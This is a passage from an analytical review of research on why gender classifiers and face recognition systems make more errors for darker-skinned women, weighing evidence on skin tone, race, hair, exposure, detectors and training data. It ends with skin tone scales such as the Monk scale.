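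"Minimal" understates the effect a little. The program had misclassified only 33 to 37 of the 212 darker-skinned women (the paper's figures don't quite agree), so lightening corrected roughly one error in seven with the simple method and one in four with the realistic one. The averages also included versions that the team had lightened only slightly, which would make the effect of a large change look smaller.

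The confidence intervals leave room for an effect too. These are the 95% intervals for the average change in score, where a negative number should mean a shift towards "female":

| | Simple shift | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women, lightened | −0.013 to 0.015 | −0.071 to −0.003 |
| Lighter-skinned women, darkened | −0.010 to 0.001 | −0.035 to 0.016 |

The interval for realistic lightening of darker-skinned women excludes zero. One interval in four could easily do so by chance, so this may mean nothing. But it came from the better method, and the change is in the direction expected if dark skin pushed the program towards "male". A small average change can also result from a few large ones. If nine women's scores fell by 0.8 and nobody else's changed, the average would fall by only 0.034.

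The result may not apply to the 2017 errors, because IBM had changed its program before the experiment and the update may have removed a sensitivity to skin tone. Nobody ran this experiment on the 2017 version, or on Microsoft's or Megvii's products.

Recolouring a finished photograph also doesn't reproduce what happens when a camera underexposes a face. If poor exposure has left the shadow beside the nose only eight brightness steps darker than the cheek, brightening both by 60 steps leaves the difference at eight. The experiment tests how the program responds to dark skin in a picture, but it can't show whether cameras record dark skin badly.

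The researchers worked for IBM, which had an interest in the answer, but their study does little to excuse the company. IBM's product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women, and the researchers called for much more varied training images.

### Short hair

When Muthukumar and colleagues looked at the darker-skinned women whom IBM's program had labelled male, they noticed that most had short hair. They counted 29 out of 33. They then sorted all the women by hair length:

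| Women classified correctly | Darker-skinned | Lighter-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

By their count, 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. This is the same kind of imbalance as in the invented example, but it doesn't explain the whole difference in error rates, because darker-skinned women had the higher error rate at either hair length. The figures in the table imply overall error rates of about 20% for darker-skinned women and 5% for lighter-skinned women. If the darker-skinned women had worn their hair short only as often as the lighter-skinned women, their error rate would have been about 16%, so hair length would account for less than a third of the gap.

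That estimate is rough because the figures for lighter-skinned women are inconsistent. If 46% of the 296 women had short hair and the program misclassified 10% of those, it made about 14 errors, but its 98.5% accuracy on the whole group means it made only four or five. Perhaps far fewer of these women had short hair, in which case hair length could account for about half of the gap.

The team had no good way to change someone's hairstyle in a photograph, so they cropped the pictures to remove the hair. IBM's product couldn't work with such tight crops. They therefore trained simple gender classifiers of their own on celebrity photographs, using two different programs to turn each face into a list of numbers. These are the percentages that each classifier got wrong:

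| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's product, with hair | 17.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM face features, no hair | 33.7% | 8.5% | 19.4% | 3.1% |
| ResNet-50 face features, no hair | 17.5% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

(The last row is for one of two settings. The other gave a wider gap between the two groups of women.)

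A gap of about 15 points between darker- and lighter-skinned women remained when the images showed no hair. A gender classifier can therefore fail darker-skinned women without information about their hair. Muthukumar and colleagues took the result as evidence that hair length does not cause the gap, but a different program may still rely on hair when the images include it. The 17-point difference between short- and long-haired darker-skinned women suggests that IBM's product relied on hair, or on something that went along with short hair.

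### Lips, eyes and make-up

To find out what a gender classifier uses, the team searched each portrait for the smallest part that was enough to get the same label as the whole portrait. This required access to the classifier's inner workings, so they built their own and trained it on 162,768 celebrity pictures. It misclassified 29.5% of darker-skinned women and 13.2% of lighter-skinned women.

For women, the search mostly picked out the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips tended to look pink or red. For men, it picked out the nose and forehead. Muthukumar and colleagues suspect that the program had learned to associate women with make-up, because celebrities wear more of it in photographs than most people do. They also point out that lips and cheekbones differ on average between women of African and European descent, so a program that learned mostly from White celebrities might do worse on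 women of African descent.

This explanation is plausible but has little direct support. The search shows what was enough for this program to label a face female, but not why it misclassified other women. Nobody changed those women's lips or make-up to see whether the errors went away.

Newer tests on computer-generated faces show that features other than skin can greatly affect accuracy. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, InsightFace was right about 84.8% of the women generated as "happy" and 28.5% of those generated as "unhappy". For DeepFace, the figures were 68.7% and 11.3%. In an earlier study, *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025), "attractive" was the only description for which InsightFace was right about more than 90% of women.

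These gaps are wider than any gap between skin types in Gender Shades. But a word such as "unhappy" may make an image generator change a woman's age, hair and make-up along with her expression, so the tests can't show which feature caused the classifiers' errors.

### Computer-generated faces

Researchers can get more control by generating several versions of the same face. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) did this in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* to separate the effects of skin tone and hair length. All four researchers worked for Amazon Web Services, whose gender classifier had done badly in the 2018 re-test, and two also had university posts.

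Their image generator turns a long list of numbers into a picture of a face. The team paid people to rate 5,000 generated faces for skin tone, hair length, apparent gender and other features, then used the ratings to work out which changes to the numbers would alter a given feature, such as making the skin darker. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so the team adjusted the method to make each change affect the other features as little as possible.

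They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of pale or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and female or male appearance. People rated these faces too, and the team used their gender ratings as the correct answers. After removing faces that looked fake, ambiguous or underage, the team had 5,335 left.

The team tested two gender classifiers of its own. On a copy of the parliamentary benchmark, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the generated faces, both made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired women, but changing skin tone made no consistent difference.

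Balakrishnan and colleagues also used regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of an error when the others stayed the same. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible. The team concludes that short hair probably explains why skin tone had seemed to affect errors on the parliamentary portraits, where hardly any lighter-skinned women had short hair.

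The same classifiers showed a skin tone gap on real portraits but none on matched faces, which is good evidence that skin tone by itself did not cause their errors. It is weaker evidence about Black women. The generator learned from mostly White faces, so some of its dark-skinned women may look like White women with darker skin. A gender classifier could do well on those faces and still misclassify a typical member of the Rwandan parliament.

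The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, which the team discovered too late to have people rate the earrings. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings would have made dark-skinned women, the group they most often misclassify, easier to classify. That could hide a real effect of skin tone. The regression has a similar weakness because it assumes that each feature has a separate effect, but the team found that the effects of skin tone and hair length depended on each other.

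*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) gives another reason for caution about generated faces. It tested programs that score how much people will like a picture, using faces whose skin lightness had been changed pixel by pixel. On generated faces, the scores seemed to depend strongly on skin lightness. On real photographs, the measured effect was about a seventh as large and went in the opposite direction. These programs weren't gender classifiers, but if lighting in generated pictures can create a false effect of skin tone in their scores, it might also create a false effect or hide a real one in tests of gender classifiers.

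AI editing of real photographs can change skin tone along with the feature being tested. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that image editors lightened the person's skin in 62% to 71% of their outputs. They did so for 72% to 75% of Indian and Black people's portraits and 44% of White people's. A tester who used such an editor to lengthen a Black woman's hair could easily lighten her skin by accident, and then attribute any improvement in accuracy to the hair.

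Other researchers change skin tone and facial features together. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edited people's faces so that they appeared to be a different race or gender. This is useful for studying how AI models treat people of different apparent races, but it can't isolate the effect of skin tone. None of these newer experiments changed skin tone alone and then tested a gender classifier, so the studies from 2018 and 2020 remain the most relevant.

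### Brightness in face recognition

Skin tone could also cause errors indirectly, by affecting how well a camera records a face. The best evidence on this comes from face recognition, which is a different task from gender classification, so it can't show what caused the errors in Gender Shades.

Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 mug shots from the MORPH collection, on a scale from 0 to 255. The average was about 139 for African American men, 144 for African American women, 188 for White men and 191 for White women. The researchers then compared pictures of different people, using one threshold for everyone. These are the false matches per million comparisons for ArcFace, an open-source program:

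| | Both faces of middling brightness | Both faces badly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 96 | 255 (too bright) |
| White women | 359 | 1,014 (too bright) |
| African American men | 374 | 462 (too dark) |
| African American women | 3,273 | 5,188 (too dark) |

Faces that were too dark or too bright increased false matches in all four groups. Wu and colleagues found that skin brightness varied less across a badly exposed face, which left the program with less information to tell two people apart. They estimated that the best brightness range was 160 to 205. About 60% of the pictures of White people fell within that range, compared with 24% for African American men and 28% for African American women. They recommend adjusting the lighting for each person.

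Even at medium brightness, though, African American women had about nine times as many false matches as White women. Exposure can't be the main reason for that gap, but it may explain some of it, because the medium category was broad and African American faces in it were probably still darker on average.

The researchers also tested a commercial program and found the opposite. At medium brightness, it had 263 false matches per million for African American women and 528 for White women. If darker skin inevitably made faces harder to tell apart, we would expect both programs to do worse on African American women.

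Bad exposure can put lighter-skinned people at a disadvantage too. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) compared pictures of the same woman from the MORPH collection and found lower same-person scores for White women. Many of the White women's pictures were so bright that parts of the face were almost white. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* cites live tests with the opposite pattern, in which darker skin went with lower same-person scores.

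When Pangelinan and colleagues selected pairs of pictures with similar brightness patterns for both groups, the gap between the groups' scores shrank by up to 57.6%. Because they selected existing pictures instead of changing the lighting, the chosen pairs may also have been alike in other ways. For example, two equally bright pictures of one woman may be more likely to come from the same day.

*Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) reports no noticeable difference between skin tones in an overall measure of image quality, although photographs of darker-skinned people scored lower for average brightness and, in some collections, for even lighting.

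In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much lighting matters. They generated 10,000 faces from five racial groups, varied the pose, lighting and expression, and attributed 42% of the remaining differences between groups to lighting. That figure deserves little weight because their formula divides the whole difference among those three factors, leaving nothing for skin tone or face shape. They also report a gap of 6.3 percentage points between ArcFace's best and worst groups, but their results by group give a gap of 4.4 points.

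In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) generated Black, White and East Asian versions of the same starting faces. Three research face recognition programs were less accurate on the Black and East Asian faces than on the White ones. The method changed skin tone and facial features together, so it can't show what caused the errors on Black faces. But the errors on East Asian faces suggest that darker skin isn't the whole explanation for racial gaps in these programs' accuracy.

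Hair also matters in face recognition because it can cover part of the face. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes an experiment by Albiero and colleagues, who found that the face filled 25% to 45% of most women's pictures in the MORPH collection and 45% to 70% of most men's. When they chose pictures of women and men that showed about the same parts of the face, women's false non-match rate, which had been higher than men's, became equal or slightly lower among both African American and White people. Women still had more false matches.

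### What was missing from the training pictures?

Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the companies had trained their products on too few faces like those of the darker-skinned women in the benchmark. Outsiders couldn't check this without seeing the companies' training pictures.

The companies' progress since then fits this explanation. All three products later made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women in the same portraits, so the women's skin and hair did not make the errors inevitable. But the companies may have changed other parts of their programs along with the training pictures.

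Balakrishnan and colleagues' two classifiers provide a partial test. They trained one on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the other on FairFace, whose makers had tried to reduce the racial imbalance in such collections. Both classifiers still did significantly worse on darker-skinned women in the copied parliamentary benchmark, so reducing the racial imbalance in the training pictures was not enough to close the gap. FairFace may still have contained few women who looked like the African parliamentarians, such as Black women with very short hair.

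Albiero and colleagues ran more thorough experiments on training data, but for face recognition and for gender instead of skin tone. They trained the same program on sets of equal size with different shares of women and men, and measured how many same-person pairs it matched when false matches were very rare. These are the results for White people in the MORPH collection:

| Training pictures | Women matched | Men matched |
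|---|---|---|
| Women only | 97.7% | 90.9% |
| Half women, half men | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Men only | 94.9% | 99.5% |

Leaving a group out of the training set substantially reduced accuracy, especially for men. But accuracy was still slightly lower for women than for men when half the training set was female. If skin tone works the same way, a company that had left darker-skinned women out of its training set could make its product much more accurate for them by including them, but it could still be less accurate for them than for other groups.

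The cause of the errors affects which pictures a company should add to its training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend more pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race. Muthukumar and colleagues want more variety in ethnicity, profession, culture and income, so that programs learn from people who don't look like celebrities. If both teams are right, darkening the skin in existing celebrity photographs would probably do little. Adding real photographs of darker-skinned women could help much more, because they would also include hairstyles and face shapes that were rare in the training data.

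## Does race or skin tone predict errors better?

Changing the skin tone in a photograph shows how software responds to skin tone alone. Another approach is to test the software on people whose race and skin tone are both recorded and see which predicts errors better. If only lightness matters, lighter-skinned Black people should get better results than darker-skinned Black people, and Black and White people with equally light skin should get the same results. If something else about race matters, results should still differ between Black and White people with equally light skin.

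The studies described here that recorded both race and skin tone tested face recognition, face detection or whole identity checks. Their results can suggest what might have gone wrong in Gender Shades, but they don't measure errors in gender classification.

### Eleven camera systems

In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), Cook, Howard and colleagues tested 11 commercial camera systems on 363 volunteers for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Each system photographed the volunteers, and one leading face recognition program scored how closely the pictures matched other pictures of the same people. The researchers used a separate photograph, taken under carefully controlled conditions with a grey background, to measure how much light each person's skin reflected. Howard and colleagues later found that this method agrees closely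 with a colorimeter.

Darker skin was associated with slower transactions and lower same-person scores. Gender, age, height and glasses also had effects, but skin reflectance had the strongest. It also predicted the results better than volunteers' self-reported race did.

The effect of skin lightness on the scores varied from camera to camera and almost vanished for the most accurate system, although the same program scored all the pictures. This is evidence against the objection that lightness might predict the scores only because it is a rough guide to other features that vary with ancestry, such as face shape. A race label is crude, and among Black Americans, lighter skin may go with such features. But if face shape or the program's training had caused the low scores, changing the camera shouldn't have made so much difference.

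The same group later tested a much larger set of 148 combinations of cameras and recognition programs (Sirotin and Vemury, 2021). For each combination, they looked for the set of personal characteristics that best predicted same-person scores. The best set included lightness for 61% of the combinations and race for only 6%, and it never included race without lightness. The 148 results aren't independent, because the combinations shared volunteers and equipment.

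*Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports effects of skin tone in 85 of 158 combinations. Scores rose with skin lightness among Black volunteers but not among White ones. Race can't explain a difference among people who all identify as Black. The lack of an effect among White volunteers could be explained if cameras have trouble only below a certain level of reflected light and nearly all of those volunteers had skin that reflected more than that.

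A lower score doesn't always produce an error, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 doesn't matter if the threshold is 0.60. But some systems failed to identify darker-skinned people more often. In DHS's 2021 tests, the median system identified 97% of lighter-skinned volunteers and 93% of darker-skinned ones, according to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*. The best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group.

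Cameras seem to be the main problem. Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) reports that errors in a later round of tests generally came from the cameras rather than the recognition programs, and that some systems had trouble properly exposing pictures of darker-skinned people.

When a system works well for nearly everyone, neither race nor skin tone predicts errors much. DHS tested the identity checks at US airport security on more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024. Both the photography and the matching worked more than 99% of the time, with no significant differences by race or skin tone, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). But MeriTalk writes that a DHS report on eight uses of the technology found differences between lighter- and darker-skinned volunteers in other systems.

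### False matches among African American men

Cook and colleagues compared pictures of the same person, so their study could not measure false matches. Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues (2020) studied both kinds of error in the MORPH mug shots, using two research programs, in *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race*. With one threshold for everyone, African Americans had more false matches and White people had more false non-matches.

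To test whether dark skin caused the false matches, the researchers looked only at African American men. They chose pairs of different men whose similarity scores were high enough to risk a false match, just above the level that one comparison in 10,000 reaches, and other pairs with mid-range scores. Three people then independently rated the skin tone in each picture from I to VI. If darker skin causes false matches, darker faces should be more common in the high-scoring pairs.

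*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* found only slight differences in skin tone ratings between the two sets of pairs. Type V was the most common rating in both, followed by IV, VI and III. The researchers repeated the test with six raters and an automatic measurement, after correcting the colours against the grey background, and again found little difference.

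The correction greatly changed the skin types assigned to some men. Before it, the automatic method put most of one African American man's 150 pictures in types I to III, because bright reflections on his forehead, nose and cheeks made his skin look lighter. After the correction, most of them were in types III to V.

The result is good evidence against the simple claim that the darker a man's skin is, the more likely he is to be mistaken for someone else. But almost none of the men were type I or II, so it covers a limited range, and it can't rule out every effect of skin tone. If half the men were type IV and half were type V, and the program confused only men of the same type, the high-scoring pairs would contain equal numbers of type IV and type V faces, just like the ordinary pairs. Skin tone would contribute to every false match, but the test would miss it because it compared how dark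 the faces were in the two sets of pairs and didn't check whether the two faces in each pair were equally dark.

Other results also don't follow a simple order from light to dark skin. Krishnapriya and colleagues describe a test on one of the US government's Janus collections in which recognition accuracy generally fell as skin got darker, but type VI was only second worst. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* cites a study in which African American men under 40 had more false matches than White men of that age. Among men aged 40 or over, White men had more, so dark skin alone can't explain the difference.

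### How both findings can be true

Bad exposure can cause a false non-match by hiding details of a dark face in one of the two pictures. A false match can happen even with excellent photographs if the program rates two different people's faces as too similar.

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) describe broad homogeneity, the tendency of face recognition programs to give higher similarity scores to two different people from the same demographic group. If most of the people on a wanted list are men, for example, an innocent man is more likely than an innocent woman to match someone on it. Biometric Update's *DHS suggests face biometrics bias reduction method, quantifies demographic effects* reports that sharing a race and gender accounted for about 10% of the variation in similarity scores.

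This tendency could exist in every group without making false matches more common in one than in another. A gap appears if the program is better at telling members of one group apart, perhaps because it was trained on more pictures of that group.

This invented example shows both problems. The threshold is 0.60, and the scores in each row follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Comparison | Average score | Errors |
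|---|---|---|
| Same person, both pictures well exposed | 0.90 | 0.13% false non-matches |
| Same person, one picture badly exposed | 0.80 | 2.3% false non-matches |
| Different people, in a group the program separates well | 0.20 | 32 false matches per million |
| Different people, in a group it separates less well | 0.30 | 1,350 false matches per million |

Better cameras would fix the problem in the second row but not the one in the fourth. A tester who looked only at same-person pairs would correctly find that exposure mattered, while one who looked only at different-person pairs might correctly find that group membership mattered. The causes aren't entirely separate, though, since Wu and colleagues found that badly exposed pictures also increased false matches.

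A large government test offers some support for this account. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial programs for NIST on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. In US mug shots, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates of any race. In pictures taken hurriedly at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false non-match rates than others. Police take mug shots with a standard set-up designed to produce good pictures of people of all races, whereas the border pictures often did not meet the usual standards.

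Black people did not have high rates of false non-matches in the mug shots, which suggests that dark skin does not always cause these errors. The comparison between the two collections is imperfect because they contain different people, and one recorded race while the other recorded country of birth. Grother and colleagues also warn that the mug shot result might have come from differences in the time between photographs, since ageing makes people harder to match.

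### East Asian faces

In the NIST test, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. One reason may be that false matches are much rarer to begin with, so the same shift multiplies them more. In the invented example, a shift of 0.10 multiplies false non-matches by 17 and false matches by more than 40.

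NIST had no measurements of skin tone. It used race labels for the mug shots and country of birth for the other pictures. It limited the comparison by country to 24 places with relatively little long-distance immigration. In good-quality photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, slightly lower for South Asian and Central American people, and lowest for Eastern Europeans.

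Ranking the groups from light to dark skin can't produce this order. Many South Asian people have darker skin than most East Asian people, yet they had fewer false matches. East Asian and Eastern European people were at opposite ends of the results, even though many of them have similarly light skin. Kärkkäinen and Joo had found that skin colour didn't help to distinguish East Asian faces from White ones, so a tester who sorted NIST's pictures by skin tone would have put many people with high and low false match rates in the same group.

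Some programs developed in China reversed part of the pattern, with low false match rates for East Asian people that were sometimes lower than for White people. Every program processed the same faces, with the same skin tones, so the difference must have come from the software. Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a rough guide to whose faces it used for training. They didn't examine the training pictures, but a difference in training faces fits the results well.

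Skin tone may still contribute to the high false match rates of African people. A program might confuse East Asian people with one another for one reason and African people for several, including poorly exposed photos. Grother and colleagues did not try to relate errors to skin tone. They noted that an algorithm for estimating skin tone might itself work better for some groups than for others.

The gaps weren't inevitable either. Several companies submitted gallery-search programs with no detectable differences in false matches between groups. One of these programs, from NEC, was by many measures the most accurate NIST had tested.

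### When a bad measurement points to race

Studies that record both labels can still reach the wrong answer if they measure one of them badly. Howard and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation based on the 345 Black and White volunteers whose skin they had measured with a colorimeter. They made up a same-person score for each volunteer using a rule in which race played no part:

score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × lightness + random noise

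They scaled age and lightness so that a typical difference in either changed the score by 0.01. The noise was larger, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

Howard and colleagues then acted as if they didn't know the rule. They gave a statistical procedure the scores along with each volunteer's gender, age, lightness and race, and let it choose which of the four to keep. The procedure rewards a model for predicting the scores closely and penalises it for each extra factor. The team repeated this 1,000 times on random resamples of the volunteers, using different measurements of lightness:

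| Source of the lightness measurement | Models that kept lightness | Models that kept race |
|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Photographs from many cameras and dates | 29.2% | 99.6% |

When skin lightness was measured with the colorimeter, the procedure nearly always kept lightness, the true cause. It kept race 16.5% of the time, about what chance would produce, because this kind of procedure keeps a useless factor roughly 16% of the time. When lightness was measured from the poorly controlled photographs, the procedure almost always kept race and usually dropped lightness. The estimated effect of lightness also fell to 0.003, less than a third of its true size.

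The procedure went wrong because race predicted the volunteers' real skin tone better than the photographs did. As a result, the procedure attributed an effect of skin lightness to race.

The danger would probably be smaller in a more varied group of people, where race predicts skin tone less well. Howard and colleagues built the effect of lightness into the simulated scores, so the simulation can't show that lightness affects real scores.

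If a study estimates skin tone from ordinary photographs and finds that race matters but skin tone doesn't, its measurement of skin tone may have been too poor to reveal an effect. Krishnapriya and colleagues' first experiment calls for some caution for this reason, because people rated skin tone from uncorrected mug shots. Their second experiment is more convincing because they corrected the pictures against a grey background, which makes measurements of lightness much more accurate.

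Skin tone can also predict errors better than race labels without causing them. If face shape caused some error, and testers recorded race only as "Black" or "White", a precise measurement of skin tone might reveal more about people's ancestry, and so about their face shape, than the race label did. Cook and colleagues' comparison of cameras is valuable partly because it gives a way to distinguish effects of skin tone from effects of face shape.

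### Five identity checks

The US General Services Administration tested five products that people use to prove their identity online. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people. For each product, each person used their own phone to photograph an identity card and take a selfie.

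The participants reported their own race or ethnicity and chose their skin tone from the Monk Skin Tone scale, a set of ten swatches that the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and released with Google in 2022. The researchers combined the swatches into three groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 10 (the darkest).

They counted a false rejection whenever a product turned away someone who was using their own card. To judge whether a group's rate was unusual, they repeatedly resampled the participants and recorded the largest difference that arose by chance in any group. This gave each product a margin around its average. The products have code names:

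| Product | False rejections | Margin, in points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Fewer rejections of Asian American and Pacific Islander people |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | More rejections of Black people and of people with Monk tones 7 to 10 |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | None |

Race and skin tone labels show a similar pattern for Dingo, which rejected more than 21.3% of Black people and more than 21.3% of people in the darkest group. But many of the same people were presumably in both groups, so this could be one finding counted twice. Separating the effects of race and skin tone would require comparing lighter- and darker-skinned Black people, or Black people with others of the same skin tone. The study reports neither comparison.

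Wombat's rejection rates differed by race label but not by skin tone. People labeled "Asian American and Pacific Islander" were rejected less often, but they have a wide range of skin tones, so their lower rate was probably spread across several Monk groups.

A product may treat people unequally even if every group is within its margin. Marmot could have rejected 7% of one group and 14% of another, and both would have been within its margin. Only 576 people chose tones 7 to 10, and their rejection rates came close to the upper limit for three products besides Dingo.

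Fatima and colleagues also couldn't tell why a product rejected someone. It might have failed to match the two faces, misread the card, or mistaken the selfie for a photograph of a picture. False rejections are therefore a broader category than false non-matches. The researchers left attempts at fraud out of the analysis, so the results don't measure false matches.

### Failing to find the face

Before a program can recognise or classify a face, it has to find one. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two camera kiosks that were already in limited use for travellers. They recorded the self-reported race of 624 volunteers and measured their skin colour with a colorimeter.

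The first kiosk failed to get a usable picture of two people, and the second failed with 44, including 9.4% of Black volunteers and 4.0% of White volunteers. Grouping people by skin lightness showed a wider range of failure rates, from 0% in one of the lightest groups to 17.7% in the darkest. The 17.7% probably represents 11 failures among 62 people, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 27%.

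The researchers then used a statistical model to see which characteristics predicted a failure when the others stayed the same. The final model included skin lightness, age, glasses and head coverings, but not race, sex or height. For someone of average age without glasses or a head covering, it predicted a failure rate of 8.0% at the darkest skin tone in the sample and 0.45% at the lightest.

This is strong evidence that lightness mattered, but weaker evidence that race had no further effect. The analysis covered only 44 failures, and the method penalised race more heavily because a label with three values (Black, White and Other) adds two parameters to the model, while lightness adds one.

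Cook and colleagues suspected the second kiosk's face detector, an old method from OpenCV, a free software library. They ran it and two other free detectors on the better kiosk's photographs and on carefully posed ones. These are the percentages of faces that each detector missed:

| Detector | Kiosk photographs | Posed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's older method | 8.36% | 0.32% |
| Dlib | 4.02% | 0% |
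| A newer neural network | 0% | 0% |

On the kiosk photographs, the model predicted that the older OpenCV method would miss 24.3% of people with the darkest skin and 0.28% of those with the lightest. Adding race to the model again did not help. The OpenCV method searches for simple patterns of light and dark, such as eyes darker than the cheeks below them, so it may fail when a dim picture has little contrast.

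The newer detector found every face in the same pictures, so the photographs of darker-skinned people contained enough information to detect their faces, and the older methods failed to use it. A company could fix this by changing one part of its software, without replacing its cameras or retraining its recognition program.

Detection failures can also make a gender classifier look more accurate than it is, because Gender Shades and the re-test left out faces that got no result. If a detector missed mostly the darkest faces, the published error rate for darker-skinned people could be too low.

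### Gender classification by race

Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, tested gender classifiers with race labels instead of skin tone. They trained five programs on FairFace and ran them on 10,954 other faces from the collection. One program misclassified 44% of all women, not much better than guessing. These are the average error rates of the other four, calculated from the published accuracy figures:

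| Race label | Women misclassified | Men misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 17% | 12% |
| Southeast Asian | 9% | 9% |
| White | 8% | 8% |
| East Asian | 8% | 8% |
| Indian | 8% | 7% |
| Middle Eastern | 6% | 4% |
| Latino | 5% | 7% |

Black women had the highest error rate in all five programs, which fits the results of Gender Shades. But the programs did about as well on Indian women as on White women, and better on Latino and Middle Eastern women. If errors rose steadily as skin got darker, White and East Asian women would have had the lowest rates.

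These results don't show whether race or skin tone better predicts gender classification errors, because Krishnan and colleagues didn't record skin tone. The programs might do badly only on very dark skin, which would be more common in the Black group than in any other. Gender Shades, in contrast, recorded skin type but not race.

The number of training pictures doesn't explain the order either. Middle Eastern women made up only 3% of the training set, the smallest share of any group, while Black women made up 7%, yet Middle Eastern women had one of the lowest error rates.

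Krishnan and colleagues also trained the programs on UTKFace, a collection in which 59% of the training faces were male. Three programs that had done reasonably well the first time now misclassified 39% of Black women, up from 18%, and 31% of White women, up from 9%. The researchers conclude that unbalanced training widens the gaps between groups, but here the gap between women and men widened much more than the gap between Black and White women. The second training set was also about an eighth the size of the first, which could have made every program worse.

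Black people made up 27% of the training pictures in UTKFace, which included slightly more Black women than White women. Black women still had the highest average error rate. Adding pictures of a group may therefore not be enough if the pictures lack variety or the program relies on features that work poorly for that group.

Krishnan and colleagues suspect that face shape contributes to the errors. They marked 68 points on each of 7,000 faces, including the corners of the eyes and points along the jaw, and had a computer sort the faces into two clusters. About 92% of the Black faces fell into one cluster, and 63% of the non-Black faces fell into the second. When they sorted only Black faces, the clusters didn't separate women from men well. They conclude that Black women's faces may be unusually similar in shape to Black men's, which would make their gender harder to classify.

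The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The researchers didn't sort the women and men of any other race in the same way, so White women and men might have been just as mixed. The positions of the points also change when someone turns or tilts their head, and FairFace contains everyday photographs in many poses. The study shows that race labels can reveal a large gap in gender classification, but not that face shape causes it.

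## Do testers today record skin tone, race or both?

Few testers record both. Large government tests of face recognition mostly record race, or use country of birth as a stand-in for it, while researchers who build face datasets for testing more often record skin tone. *Skin Deep* reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone, and only 13 also used race, ethnicity or nationality in some way. Much of the work since Gender Shades has gone into finding a better skin tone scale than the Fitzpatrick types, which describe how skin reacts to sun.

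### The Monk scale

The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten steps, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Annotators usually see each step as a shaded ball, which shows how one skin tone varies with the light. Researchers who need exact colours can use flat swatches instead. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) explains that ten steps cover a wider range of skin tones than Fitzpatrick's six without overloading annotators, as an older 36-shade chart might. Monk and five Google employees wrote the paper.

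The main purpose was to represent darker skin better. The product manager Xango Eyeé argues in Google's *A closer look at the research* that testers can't know how well a program works for people with darker skin if their scale leaves out most of those people's skin tones.

Monk and Eyee (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, report a survey of 2,214 people in the United States. Respondents, especially women, people of colour and people with darker skin, found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the Monk scale. They felt about as well represented by the Monk scale's 10 shades as by the 40 shades sold by the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. The survey didn't test whether annotators could use any of these scales accurately.

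### Do annotators agree?

Schumann and colleagues photographed 19 people, who together covered all ten steps of the Monk scale, in good and bad lighting. Monk decided the correct label for each person. The researchers planned to compare his labels with experts' ratings, but in a pilot, dermatologists tended to judge the skin they imagined under people's clothes, so the researchers hired photographers instead, five in India and five in the United States.

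In each country, the photographers' median rating was within one step of Monk's label for more than 80% of the pictures. But the two groups differed significantly on three pictures. The Indian photographers mostly rated one person at steps 3 to 5, and the Americans rated the same person at steps 5 to 7.

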